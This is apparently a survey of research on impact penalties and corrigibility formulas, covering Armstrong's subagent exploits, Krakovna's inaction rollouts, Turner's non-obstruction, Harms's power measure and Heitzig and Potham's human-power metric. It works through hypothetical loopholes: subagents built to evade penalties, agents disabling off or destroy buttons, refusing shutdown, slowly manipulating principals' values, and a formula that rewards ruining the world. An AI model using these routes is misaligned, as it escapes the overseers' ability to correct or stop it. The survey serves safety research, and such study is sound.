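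Armstrong's argument applies only partly to this design. The overseers score the action itself, so an agent gains nothing by keeping its own measured abilities constant. If it proposes to launch a separate program, the overseers can object. But if they miss the danger and the program starts, the agent can choose the baseline action from then on, and the penalty is zero whatever the program does. The proof assumes the loss is zero too. If the system recorded the program's harm as a loss, λ would rise, but this would only make the agent choose the baseline, which it is already doing.

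The programming test couldn't reveal this flaw, because each task was separate and a patch had no effect on later ones. A target rate is also poorly suited to preventing a single disastrous launch, since one launch in 300 steps is a rate of 0.3%, well below every target in the table. Overman and Bayati write that the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should accompany monitoring of individual actions.

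### Agents that spawn other agents

Nayebi uses a form of AUP as one of an agent's five goals. From highest weight to lowest, the agent should wait for human approval before acting, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, have little impact (the AUP goal), and do its task. The weights are meant to ensure that the agent never does worse on any of the first four goals in order to do better on the task.

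The impact goal uses the stepwise inaction baseline. After each step, the agent compares the expected values of several auxiliary quantities with what they would have been if it had done nothing on that step. One suggested quantity is the chance that somebody could switch the agent off within a set number of steps. Another is whether the agent still has its original goals and weights.

These quantities still refer to one particular agent, even though they don't measure what it could achieve. The agent can leave its own off switch and goals untouched while building a subagent without an off switch, so the penalty by itself is open to Armstrong's argument. Nayebi handles subagents separately, through an explicit "spawn" action defined so that every new agent inherits the same five goals, and claims a guarantee on this basis for agents that spawn others over many steps. Nayebi also proves that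 no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these safety conditions, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

Inheritance works only if the goals refer to the right agent. In an exchange under the *Appendix*, Armstrong explained that his subagent has the same goal as the original agent, including the penalty, except that the penalty still refers to the original. Likewise, an inherited goal to "keep the off switch working" has to refer to the new agent's own switch. Nayebi's examples of possible actions include "write" as well as "spawn," so the agent could write a script instead of spawning an agent, which is the same loophole as in Hudson's rule for helpers.

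The main protection against this is human approval, because an agent that always waits can't write the script unless somebody agrees to it. The extended version, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), first proves that in a single round the agent always waits and tells the truth, so the impact goal affects only which truthful message the agent sends.

The guarantee for many steps also requires a very restrictive assumption. Three safety margins must each exceed 2W · γ/(1 − γ), where W is the sum of the four safety weights plus the most that the task can contribute. The impact goal has the smallest safety weight, w, so W is greater than 4w. One of the three margins can be at most w, so the assumption can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means that γ must be below 1/9. A reward one step later would then count for less than a ninth of the same reward now, so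 the theorem gives no guarantee for an agent with γ = 0.99.

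## Penalties that simulate the future under a default policy

A penalty with a stepwise inaction baseline compares the world with how it would look if the agent had skipped its last action. This misses harm that takes time to appear. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and two steps later the vase falls off the end and breaks. Right after the action, the vase is intact, so there is nothing to penalize. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so there is still no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore penalize an action's future effects when the agent takes the action.

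### Comparing two simulated futures

A simulator runs the world forward twice with the agent doing nothing, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state. These simulations are called *inaction rollouts*. The vase breaks in the first rollout but not in the second, where the agent never put it on the belt.

Turner and colleagues compared the two rollouts at a single later step, so a check nine steps ahead would miss a vase that broke on the tenth. Krakovna and colleagues compare every step. Let Vₓ(s) be some measure of how good state s is, such as how well the agent could score on auxiliary goal x from there. The *rollout value* of s is

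RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · [Vₓ(s₀) + γVₓ(s₁) + γ²Vₓ(s₂) + …]

Here s₀ is s, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow if the agent does nothing. The penalty compares the rollout values of the actual state and the baseline state. The weights add up to 1, so a rollout value is a weighted average over the future, with later steps counting for less.

Let V be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it breaks. With γ = 0.99, the rollout value is 0.01 × (1 + 0.99) = 0.0199 after the action and 1 for the baseline, a difference of γ², or about 0.98. A vase that broke after 100 steps would add only 0.37 to the penalty, and one that broke after 500 steps would add 0.007, so the penalty still leaves out most of a very slow harm.

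Inaction rollouts also evaluate each action as if the agent would never act again. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout it takes off but can't control its landing, so it may be penalized for a fall that would never happen. Designers might avoid this by having the simulated agent follow a different default policy, π₀.

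### A subagent that can tell the simulation from reality

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows how an agent could exploit such a policy. In Armstrong's gridworld, the agent wants any robot to reach a blue button, and its penalty depends on how soon it could get a robot onto a red one. Suppose that π₀ is to walk back to a charging station, and that the penalty still compares the agent's last action with doing nothing. The agent builds a subagent and gives it two rules:

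- While the agent follows π₀, preserve its ability to get the red button pressed.
- If the agent ever does anything else, do whatever you like.

When the agent switches the subagent on, the penalty compares two simulated futures. The agent walks to the charging station in both, but the subagent exists in only one. In that future, the subagent keeps the agent's prospects the same, so the penalty is zero. In reality, the agent stands still, and when the subagent sees this, it stops following the first rule. Later penalties are also zero because the agent does nothing from then on.

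The subagent can tell the two worlds apart on the first turn when π₀ would have the agent move and the agent stands still instead. If π₀ began with three pauses, the subagent would have to hold back for three turns. Standing still works as a signal because it is also the action used for comparison. Armstrong corrected the post after a commenter pointed out that spinning on the spot wouldn't work, because the penalty would compare a future where the agent had spun and the subagent acted freely with one where the agent had waited and the subagent held back.

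The subagent has to know whether the agent is following π₀. Here it only needs to see that the agent isn't walking, though Armstrong suggests the agent could let the subagent read its mind. In the simulation, the subagent may also not know which auxiliary goal the agent will pursue after following π₀ for a while. It then has to keep all the possible auxiliary goals within reach, which could be difficult, but it never has to do this in reality.

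The penalty constrains real behavior only through the first term of the rollout value, Vₓ(s₀). This term depends on the actual state right after the agent switches the subagent on, before the simulated agent has taken a step. If the agent's prospects in that state don't match the baseline, it incurs a penalty. The subagent from the previous section avoided this by doing nothing for its first two turns, and the term's weight is only 1 − γ, or 0.1 if γ is 0.9. The other terms restrict the subagent only in a future where the agent goes to the charging station, which the agent never does.

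### Whether building the subagent already costs enough

Krakovna defended inaction rollouts in the discussion of Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020). If the agent does nothing after building the subagent, an inaction rollout simulates what the subagent will really do, so any effect the subagent has on the auxiliary goals adds to the penalty for building it. The agent can avoid this penalty only if the subagent achieves none of those goals, and designers can choose goals that make this difficult. For example, they could add a reward for the world being in any state except the one before the agent built the subagent. If nothing else is changing the world, doing nothing keeps it in that state, but any action by the subagent changes it.

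Armstrong objected that this requires a general definition of a subagent, which he thought was probably impossible. Krakovna replied that designers only need to recognize the starting state. Krakovna seems right on this point, since the extra reward never refers to subagents.

Armstrong's other objection is harder to answer. For the agent to choose to build a subagent, doing so only has to incur a smaller penalty than the safe ways of doing the job, and a subagent with precise control over the auxiliary rewards might achieve this. Krakovna's example could produce a very small penalty if the penalty measures attainable rewards. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 the first time the world changes, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the subagent changes the world immediately, the value is 1. Without the subagent, the agent could change the world itself one turn later, for a value of 0.9, which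 is only 0.1 less.

Krakovna also acknowledged that an agent driving on a winding road could benefit from building a subagent. Suppose the penalty counts gains as well as losses, and avoiding a crash counts as a gain of 1. An agent that drives around 50 bends gets a penalty of 1 at each, because it would have crashed if it had done nothing, for a total of 50. Before setting off, it could instead build a subagent to do the driving. The penalty would then compare a safe trip with a parked car, and it could be close to zero because neither future contains a crash. Krakovna described this as a general problem with inaction rollouts that needs fixing.

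Inaction rollouts therefore do count the subagent's actual effect on the auxiliary goals, as Krakovna argues, but Armstrong is right that the resulting penalty may be too small to stop the agent from building the subagent. The charging-station trick avoids even this small penalty, because the simulation shows behavior that never happens.

### When the simulated agent acts like the real one

If π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, the trick fails. The agent has to stay inactive in reality to avoid later penalties, and it is inactive in the simulation too, so a subagent that behaves well whenever the agent is inactive has to behave well all the time. The trick also fails if the simulated agent follows the real agent's own policy. Armstrong therefore recommends using the same policy for the one-step comparison and the rollouts.

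The penalty for switching on the subagent now covers the subagent's entire future. One rollout simulates what will really happen, and the other simulates what would have happened if the agent had left the subagent off and done nothing from then on. The comparison is the same as with an inaction baseline that starts at that moment. The agent has slightly more freedom than under a baseline that starts with the episode, because it chooses when to switch the subagent on.

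Because the penalty averages over time, the subagent could also reduce the agent's prospects for a while, then improve them enough to restore the average. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 0.10 at each of the first seven steps and a gain of 0.11 at every later step nearly cancel out. Armstrong also considered a stricter formula that prevents this by comparing the two futures at each step and then adding up the differences.

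Lindner and colleagues want researchers to develop rollouts that use policies other than inaction, such as the agent's current policy. The simulated agent could then land after its jump. But these rollouts need a more complete model of the world, one that can predict the results of everything the agent might do, rather than only what happens when it does nothing. The penalty also changes as the agent learns, since each change in its policy changes the simulated future.

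Sampling can reduce the computation. The designer draws a random number N, simulates N steps from each state and compares only the two final states. If N is drawn with probability (1 − γ)γᴺ, the average over many draws approaches the rollout value. A single draw is unreliable, though. If a vase breaks after 100 steps and γ = 0.99, the simulation has only a 37% chance of running long enough to include the break.

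### Comparing the world with one where the agent never acted

The *episode-start inaction baseline* is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since it was switched on. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) recommends it because inaction rollouts miss some delayed effects. In the paper's example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, even if it is about to close it again. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so closing the door doesn't reduce its penalty. The episode-start baseline compares the outcome with a house where nobody opened the door, so the agent has a reason to close it.

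Their method rewards the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks. The reward for each task is γ raised to the larger of n, the number of steps the agent would need for the task, and n′, the number it would need if it had done nothing so far. The agent therefore loses some reward if it needs 8 steps instead of 5, but gains nothing if it needs 5 instead of 8.

Without the baseline, an agent using an exact version of this method took the sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. With the baseline, the agent left the sushi alone and avoided side effects in the three other worlds where the researchers could run the exact version. The researchers also tested a neural network that approximated the method. The baseline reduced the network's rate of interference with the sushi from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. In the hardest world, with three boxes to push, the network still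 caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues would reward an agent with the episode-start baseline at every step while the rescued vase is safe, so that it would lose more reward by putting the vase back on the belt than it would avoid in penalties. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to do this might also outweigh other harms in states where the vase is safe. Some tasks also have no finished state to reward, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its job has a reason to avoid being shut down.

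Chance events complicate the comparison too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person will knock over a vase. If the baseline is the average outcome, it contains 0.9 of a vase, and the agent gets a penalty of 0.9 whenever the person breaks it. This gives the agent a reason to interfere with the person. Krakovna and colleagues would instead compare the world with one where the same chance events occur, so that the vase breaks in both, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulation. Lindner and colleagues prefer to compare probabilities averaged over outside disturbances. In a chaotic world, a robot can change next month's weather just by moving around, so comparing two specific futures would make almost every action look like a large impact.

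### A shortcut past the red button

A subagent can also get around part of this baseline. In Armstrong's gridworld, the agent starts eight moves from the red button, so its red-button value, discounted by γ = 0.9 per turn, is 0.9⁸ = 0.430. Nothing changes if the agent does nothing, so the baseline value stays at 0.430 throughout the episode. If the penalty counts only increases over this baseline, the agent avoids it by staying at least eight moves from the red button.

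A short corridor leads to the blue button in 9 turns but passes right next to the red one. A long, winding corridor takes 28 turns and stays far enough away. The table compares the agent's options, assuming it needs five turns to build a subagent.

| Plan | Turns | Reward | Highest penalty in one turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the long corridor | 28 | 0.052 | 0 |
| Agent takes the short corridor | 9 | 0.387 | 0.470 |
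| Agent builds a subagent, which takes the short corridor | 14 | 0.229 | 0 |

If the agent walks down the short corridor itself, it comes within one move of the red button, where the value is 0.9, or 0.470 above the baseline. If the subagent goes there instead, the agent is still eight moves away and the subagent doesn't obey it, so the value stays at the baseline of 0.430. When the penalty's weight is high, building the subagent is the best choice as long as it takes fewer than 19 turns.

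The agent permanently fixes the subagent's program before attaching the legs, because if it could still change the program of a nearly finished subagent, it might be able to send the subagent to the red button, which would raise the agent's measured power. The program has the subagent wait until the agent is clearly not trying to reach the red button. *Appendix* adds that in a world that changes on its own, assembling a suitable subagent could be easier or harder.

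### Power gained and power lost

The penalty still constrains the subagent. Pressing the red button would raise the agent's score, as making paperclips did in the previous section, so the subagent would have to take a longer route if the only short one ran over the button. But it can come within one move of the button without penalty. The agent has to avoid gaining the power to press the button, while the subagent only has to avoid pressing it.

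Armstrong makes this difference clearer by changing the auxiliary goal so that it gives a reward only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can now walk onto the button, pause for one extra turn and leave without producing a reward. The agent would be penalized for doing the same, because approaching the button makes it more able to collect the reward, even if it intends to pause.

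The general reason is that three quantities always come in the same order:

what actually happens ≤ what the agent could achieve ≤ what the pair could achieve

The penalty measures the best score the agent could get on an auxiliary goal while the subagent follows its program. When the subagent stands next to the red button, that score is 0.430. What the agent and subagent actually do scores 0 on the same goal, and they could score up to 0.9 if both pursued it.

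A penalty for gaining power keeps the middle quantity low, which limits what actually happens but not what the agent and its subagent could do together. A penalty for losing power keeps the middle quantity high, and the pair's power can't be lower than that quantity. Penalties for losing power therefore remain more effective when the agent builds a subagent.

In another of Armstrong's examples, the red button is 15 turns away, so its value is 0.206, and there is only one set of legs. If the agent gives its legs to an independent subagent, it can no longer reach the button and gets a penalty of 0.206. Having the subagent press the button wouldn't help for long, because the button gives its reward only once and the value is zero from then on. The agent avoids the penalty only if the subagent would go to the red button when told to.

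A penalty for both gains and losses combines these constraints. If the agent starts eight moves from the button and gives away its legs, the subagent must stay within eight moves of the button, ready to obey, but take exactly eight turns to reach it. Armstrong compares this to carrying very little cash but having a bank card that can provide more at any time.

Penalizing only losses of power isn't enough to keep an agent under control. Like the agents trained with the loss-only version of AUP in the previous section, agents in Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments with the episode-start baseline disabled their off switch unless the penalty also counted gains. A subagent can weaken the penalty on gains, which is what protected the off switch. The 2020 method of rewarding future tasks doesn't penalize gains.

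### Agents that restrict themselves

The agent can get even more reward by disabling its own ability to turn while walking, as in the previous section, than by building a subagent. If this takes one turn, the agent can go down the short corridor itself and reach the blue button in 10 turns, for a reward of 0.349, compared with 0.229 for building a subagent.

A penalty that also counted losses would catch this, since the agent's red-button value falls from 0.430 to zero when it can no longer turn toward the button. But the agent could build a device that delays it only if it heads for the red button, making the trip take exactly eight turns. Its red-button value would then be 0.430 even when the agent is right next to the button. Since the agent never actually heads for the button, the device would not slow it down.

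Armstrong's most extreme example is an agent that builds a copy of itself around itself. The copy has a weaker penalty and promises to obey the original's orders in certain circumstances, which never arise because the original never gives an order. The promise keeps the original's measured power at the level the penalty requires, while the copy, which is in effect the same agent with fewer restrictions, can become very powerful.

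Simulating the agent's own policy would only partly fix this. The original would stay silent in the simulation, as it does in reality, so the simulation would show what the copy really does. But if the penalty measures attainable utility, it still depends on what the original could achieve at each simulated step by giving an order, and the copy's promise determines that. A non-indexical measure, such as the number of intact vases, would discourage the original from building a copy that breaks vases, but not from building one that only gains the power to break them.

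## Measuring obedience over values the user might have had

Attainable utility penalties measure what the agent could do, and an agent can keep that measure steady while a subagent does the work. Other proposals measure what people could do while the agent is running. Under these proposals, an agent is corrigible if people could steer it well whatever they wanted. Designers then don't need to know what people really want, but the agent only ever meets one of the cases in the test, and the rest are hypothetical.

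### Non-obstruction

In 2020, Alex Turner proposed a simple condition of this kind, *non-obstruction*. Let S be a set of goals that people might have, and let pol(P) be the policy they would follow if their goal were P. An AI is non-obstructive over S if, for every goal P in S,

V_P(AI on, pol(P)) ≥ V_P(AI off, pol(P))

Here V_P is attainable utility for people instead of the agent. It is how well people who want P could expect to do.

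In an example adapted from Turner's, people can get donuts or a dog by themselves, but they can't make pancakes. Getting what they want is worth 1.

| What people want | AI off | AI always makes pancakes | AI asks, then obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Donuts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Because the AI has one policy for all three rows, it can pass in every row only if people's choices still affect what happens. The condition also covers some manipulation without requiring a definition of it. If a shopper who asks an AI for advice would end up with blue shoes whatever color they liked, the AI has obstructed most of the preferences they might have had.

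Turner regards non-obstruction as the main benefit people hope to get from corrigibility, although an AI can have either property without the other. An AI that hurts one random person a day and never resists shutdown is corrigible but obstructs many goals. An AI that hides, compensates people for the little energy it uses and later destroys itself obstructs nobody, even though nobody could have corrected it.

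Like an impact penalty, the condition depends on its baseline. If some other AI would soon kill everyone anyway, an AI that kills everyone first counts as non-obstructive. Turner would avoid this by comparing what people could achieve by their own efforts over a limited time, such as a month or a year.

A critic raised the harder problem that pol(P) may describe people who pursue their goals better than real people do. An AI that helps anyone who acts competently but lets any mistake lead to disaster would then pass the test, because the hypothetical people make no mistakes. Turner replied that non-obstruction is a way of understanding why corrigibility is desirable, and that he never meant it as a constraint for an AI to optimize against. The critic also disliked a rule that rejects a large gain for many goals if it means a tiny loss for one. Turner suggested allowing a small margin, such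 as requiring people to keep at least 98% of what they could have achieved.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formalize non-obstruction alongside *shutdown instructability*, a variant of corrigibility. They prove that shutdown instructability implies appropriate shutdown behavior, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. People are vigilant if they ask for a shutdown whenever the agent would harm them by continuing. If an agent stays non-obstructive under every change to people's goals and behavior that leaves them vigilant, it must be obedient and keep them vigilant. A condition on hypothetical people can therefore constrain an agent's actual behavior, if it covers enough of them and describes them correctly.

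### Harms's measure of power

Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a quantity that an agent could pursue. In a series of essays in 2024, he proposed making corrigibility an agent's only goal, which he calls *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, or CAST. The 2015 shutdown requirements assume an agent that also has a normal goal, and Harms expected any such goal to erode the agent's corrigibility. A CAST agent instead tries to increase the power of its *principal*, the person or group who may correct it.

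Harms defined the principal's power as

power = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

- v is a set of values the principal might have. It comes from a fixed distribution, Q, which favors simple values. v(d) is how good the outcome d is by those values.
- v′ is a second set, drawn separately from Q. These are the values the principal has in the hypothetical world.
- d is the outcome if the principal has the values v′ but acts like someone with the values v.
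- d′ is the outcome if the principal has the values v′ and acts accordingly.

The first average measures how well acting on v serves v, even when the principal's real values are different. The second is a baseline, meant to make the principal's power zero when their actions change nothing.

Harms explains the odd separation of actions from values with the example of a queen, Alice, who rates broccoli at −50, cake at 10 and pizza at 80. She orders her favorite 90% of the time and each of the other two 5%.

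| Alice's servants | First average | Baseline | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Ignore her orders and read her face | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |

The servants in the last row always bring Alice pizza, but she has no power over her meals because her orders make no difference. Her power would also be zero if the servants pressured her into ordering pizza regardless of what she liked.

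Q has to stay fixed because an agent that used the principal's actual distribution of values could often raise its score by making those values more random.

### How ruining the world scores 50.5

In 2025, Harms reported that an agent maximizing this quantity would ruin the world. The problem is easiest to see if the principal's action fully reveals the values behind it and the agent also knows what values the principal has. The agent can then follow this policy:

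- If the action and the values don't match, obey the action.
- If they match, ruin the world.

Suppose two sets of values, A and B, are equally likely. Each assigns 1 to its favored outcome, 0 to the other's favored outcome, and −100 to ruin. The table gives the first term minus the baseline.

| Values v and v′ | Obedient agent | Ruinous agent |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 − 1 = 0 | −100 − (−100) = 0 |
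| Different | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−100) = 101 |
| Average | 0.5 | 50.5 |

When v and v′ are the same, both terms describe the same outcome and cancel, so ruin doesn't lower the agent's score. When they differ, the first term describes a principal who acts against their own values and an agent that obeys. The second term, the baseline, describes a principal who acts on their values and an agent that ruins that principal's world. The ruin lowers the baseline by 100 points, which raises the agent's score by 100.

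Real people mostly act on their values, so a principal who wants A will usually ask for A, and the ruinous agent will respond with an outcome worth −100. The agent obeys only in a hypothetical world where people ask for things they don't want.

This measure is worse than a vacuous condition, which would only leave the agent free to do harm, because it rewards the agent for harm and gives a larger reward for greater harm. If ruin were worth −1,000 instead of −100, the ruinous policy would score 500.5. Adding more possible sets of values would not help. With ten equally likely sets instead of two, obedience scores 0.9 and the ruinous policy scores 90.9.

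As with the compensation for shutdown, the problem comes from subtracting a term that represents value. Harms nearly noticed this in 2024, when he wrote that an agent might raise the score by ensuring that worlds that suit one set of values are terrible by the standards of others. He left the point for later, and as far as he knows, none of the researchers who read the essays spotted the flaw. He found it while working through a toy problem a reader had asked about.

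By then, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025), a research plan, had listed reinforcement learning with a formal corrigibility metric as one of five ways to train a corrigible agent, and had referred to Harms's essays for the metric. Harms had warned in those essays that it would be a grave mistake to build training around their formulas, because he trusted people to recognize subtly incorrigible behavior in concrete examples much more than he trusted an equation to do so.

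### Repairs to the formula

The obvious fix is to delete the baseline and maximize only the first average. In the example, obedience then scores 1 and the ruinous policy scores −49.5. But Harms saw a new problem when the principal's instructions are unclear. The agent then does best by serving the values most common in Q, and it could serve most values better with more money and computing power. It might therefore gather both until the principal clarified the instructions. It would still have a reason to help the principal communicate clearly, but Harms found the incentive to gather resources worrying.

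His other repair keeps the baseline but draws a third set of values, v*, for the principal in it. The baseline principal then has values v* but acts on v′, so in both terms actions match values only by coincidence. In the example, obedience scores 0.5 and the ruinous policy scores 0.25.

This version still contains the minus sign, and the risk Harms noted in 2024 remains. Suppose the agent can carry out A's request in a way that is worth 0.9 to someone with values A but −100 to someone with values B, and that the reverse holds for B's requests. The first average is 0.9. In the baseline, the action suits v half the time, so the average is (0.9 − 100)/2, or −49.55. Subtracting the baseline gives the agent a score of 50.45 for following instructions in the way that most harms people with the other values, which the principal would barely notice.

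Harms also objected that the second repair makes the formula more complicated, and that the formula no longer captures what people ordinarily mean by power. A more direct approach would be to choose the agent's policy using a model in which the agent can learn what the principal wants only from the principal's actions. Harms rejected this because a real agent may have other ways to find out, and nobody could then know how the chosen policy would behave.

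He concluded that people should discard the formula, except as a cautionary tale. He still considers corrigibility a better target than human values as a whole, because it is simpler and because developers might recover if they narrowly missed it. But he has become less confident that they could reach it by fixing one flaw at a time. He expects that, without a good theory of how such minds work, the visible signs of trouble will disappear well before the underlying flaws do.

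### Keeping people's values as they would have been

Increasing the principal's power was only part of Harms's proposal. If an agent could give people more power by first reshaping what they want, nothing in the power measure would discourage it, so he added a second factor:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

Empowerment is the principal's expected power under the agent's policy π, minus their power under the *null policy* π₀, in which the agent does nothing. P(V | π) is the distribution of values the principal would actually have under π. The factor sim is 1 when this distribution matches the one under π₀, and falls toward 0 as the two diverge. This factor doesn't protect against the ruinous policy above, because an agent following that policy waits until the principal has acted and doesn't change their values.

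Harms knew the factor was crude, since it would discourage an agent from even discussing the history of philosophy. Wei Dai raised a more serious objection, that it also stops the agent from protecting people against manipulation by others, possibly even when they ask for protection.

Suppose a propaganda campaign would give the principal the values B with 90% probability if the agent did nothing. The principal asks for help, and the agent blocks the campaign, lowering the probability to 5%. One similarity measure Harms suggests is e to the power −D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This gives a similarity of 0.14, so the agent loses 86% of its score by helping. Harms agreed with the objection and thought the problem went further, because the agent also couldn't let the principal use general tools, such as a fortress, to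 keep manipulators out. In the extreme case, Harms thought, the agent might carry out the manipulation itself.

The null policy leads to stranger results over longer periods. If the agent did nothing, people would probably switch it off and build another. If that second agent would change people's values, the first agent has a reason to change them in the same way.

Harms suggests comparing the principal's values with what they would be if the agent froze only for the present moment. He imagines a quantum coin that has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of making the agent freeze for a minute. Freezing for a minute would hardly affect what the principal wants, so the agent could build the fortress without much penalty.

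This is a stepwise baseline applied to values, and it shares the weakness that an agent loses almost nothing by manipulating the principal slowly. For example, an agent might make the principal 0.1 percentage points more likely to hold the values B each minute, and so take 400 minutes to raise the probability from 50% to 90%. When each minute is compared with freezing for that minute, the similarity never falls below 0.99999. If the agent made the whole change at once, the similarity would be 0.69.

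Harms also wanted the power measure to focus on the present. If the agent adds up its score over many days, obeying a command to shut down today reduces the power of tomorrow's principal, who would lose a useful agent. The formula draws everyone's values from Q regardless of the evidence, so the agent can't take into account that tomorrow's principal will probably want it off too, and it might refuse to shut down.

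Wei Dai took the exchange to mean that researchers had made essentially no progress on avoiding manipulation without first understanding human values. Harms accepted that his formula requires the agent to understand those values at least roughly. He would start training with uncontroversial examples of manipulation in a few familiar tasks, and teach the agent to stay passive everywhere else.

### Counting the goals that people could reach

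Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, also have an AI increase human power, but they measure that power without subtracting a baseline. The power of a person h in state s, in bits, is

W_h(s) = log₂ Σ_g V(s, g)^ζ

The sum covers every goal g the person might have. V(s, g) is the probability that they would reach g if they wanted it, given how people behave and what the AI will actually do. A person who can reach any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits.

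The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favors reliable choices. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of possible results, is worth log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

The AI adds up 2^(−W_h) over all the people and tries to keep the total small. Someone with one bit of power contributes 0.5, and someone with none contributes 1. If two people have one bit each, the total is 1. Taking away the first person's last choice would raise the total above 1, however much power the second person gained, so the AI will not make that trade.

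In a small gridworld, a person wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door. The robot didn't know the person's goal and counted every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that an agent can learn a useful sequence of actions without guessing what the person wants. However, the test had only one person and one door, and the goals didn't conflict.

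Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar formula from axioms. They replace the probability V with a discounted one, C, so goals that take longer to reach count for less. They prove what the resulting AI would do in several simple situations. For example, if people choose the wrong command 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, an AI concerned only with their present power asks for one confirmation before it obeys. This raises the chance that it does the right task from 90% to about 99%.

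The AI also avoids offering too many options, because it can't raise its score simply by adding choices that people are too overwhelmed to use. In the model of an imperfect chooser, people pick the option they want with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where k is the number of options and β is how rational they are. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options and is worth 2.4 bits, while a menu with 100 options is worth only 1.5 bits.

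### Abilities that people never get to use

Harms's ruinous policy would score badly on this measure. Heitzig and Potham pair each hypothetical goal with the behavior it would produce, so if their model of people is accurate, the cases they count include the real situation. An AI that ruined the world whenever people acted on their goals would make almost every goal unreachable, and people's power would fall close to zero bits.

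But the measure counts what people could do, whether or not they ever want to do it. Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals, including stopping the AI, and people could achieve each with 90% probability. If the AI locks the control room, its overseers can no longer stop it, which lowers their power by 0.0014 bits. If running without interruption lets the AI raise the other probabilities to 91%, their power rises by about 0.03 bits, so locking the room increases their measured power overall.

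The result depends on how the designers list the goals. If each of the other goals appears twice, once with the AI running and once with it stopped, the lock removes half of the goals, a loss of one bit. Neither list measures how much the overseers need the button.

In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the AI has a pause button and a destroy button, and it can disable either. For most settings of the model, it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they pressed it. The 2025 version adds that the AI would keep the destroy button working only if it considered people very unlikely to press it. The AI may even disable the pause button if people gain a lot from its help.

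The AI gets no credit for an ability that people can never use, because C is zero for a goal they would never reach. But it can still get credit while it delays. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, a choice between two outcomes is worth 0.71 bits even if the AI will take ten steps to carry it out. Once the AI has irreversibly carried out the choice, the person has 0 bits left. Heitzig and Potham note that an AI that also values people's future power will ask for more confirmations, because delay keeps people's options open. Someone who just wants the job done might not appreciate the extra confirmations.

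Turner's *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021) leaves more room for useless control. It measures the maximum information that people's current policy could carry about the AI's policy at a later time. If people can reliably install any of eight policies, the score is three bits. Suppose instead that people can make three yes-or-no corrections to a policy that covers ten situations, only three of which will ever arise. The score is three bits whether the corrections affect those three situations or three that never arise. Turner points out that an AI could steer people toward such useless changes, though not if people could specify its whole policy.

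A commenter noted that the measure includes any policy people could follow, even ones they never would. An AI that promised to obey anyone who first entered its eternal torture chamber could therefore score highly. Turner replied that he was measuring one aspect of corrigibility and didn't intend the measure as a solution.

Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids the torture chamber if its model of people is realistic. If the model assumes that people know about a stop command on page 400 of a manual, the measure counts the command as a real ability even if nobody has read that far. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce such convenient but inaccurate models, and they call for independent attempts to break the design. They also expect the AI to mislead people about each other's behavior in some situations where false beliefs would help those people reach more goals, and they suggest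 a penalty for such beliefs.

They also mention weighting each goal by how likely people are to have it. This would give more protection to abilities that people are likely to use. But the AI would then have to learn what people want, which the original design deliberately avoids, and it would have less reason to protect a stop button that it expected nobody to press.

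## Requiring that a safe way back always exists

An AI can score well on measures of human power because of abilities that people never use. Engineers who build robots and aircraft often use a narrower hypothetical condition, which allows a machine to do something only if it could still get back to safety afterward. Skiers follow the same rule when they avoid a slope that leads into a valley with no lift. The condition has worked well in practice, mainly because engineers usually also build something that carries out the return when needed.

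### Exploring only where return is likely

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try unfamiliar actions. Most efficient methods for doing this assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This assumption is false for a robot helicopter, which can't take off again after a crash. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) drop the assumption and restrict the agent's policy instead.

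Their agent starts from a home state, s₀, and isn't sure how its environment works. It explores until a random *recall time*, T, when somebody ends the experiment. The exploration policy is *δ-safe* if there is a single return policy, π_r, for which

E[P(π_r reaches s₀ from S_T)] ≥ δ

S_T is the agent's state when the recall comes. E averages over the recall time, chance events and every way the agent thinks the environment might work. With δ = 0.98, the return policy must get the agent home at least 98% of the time.

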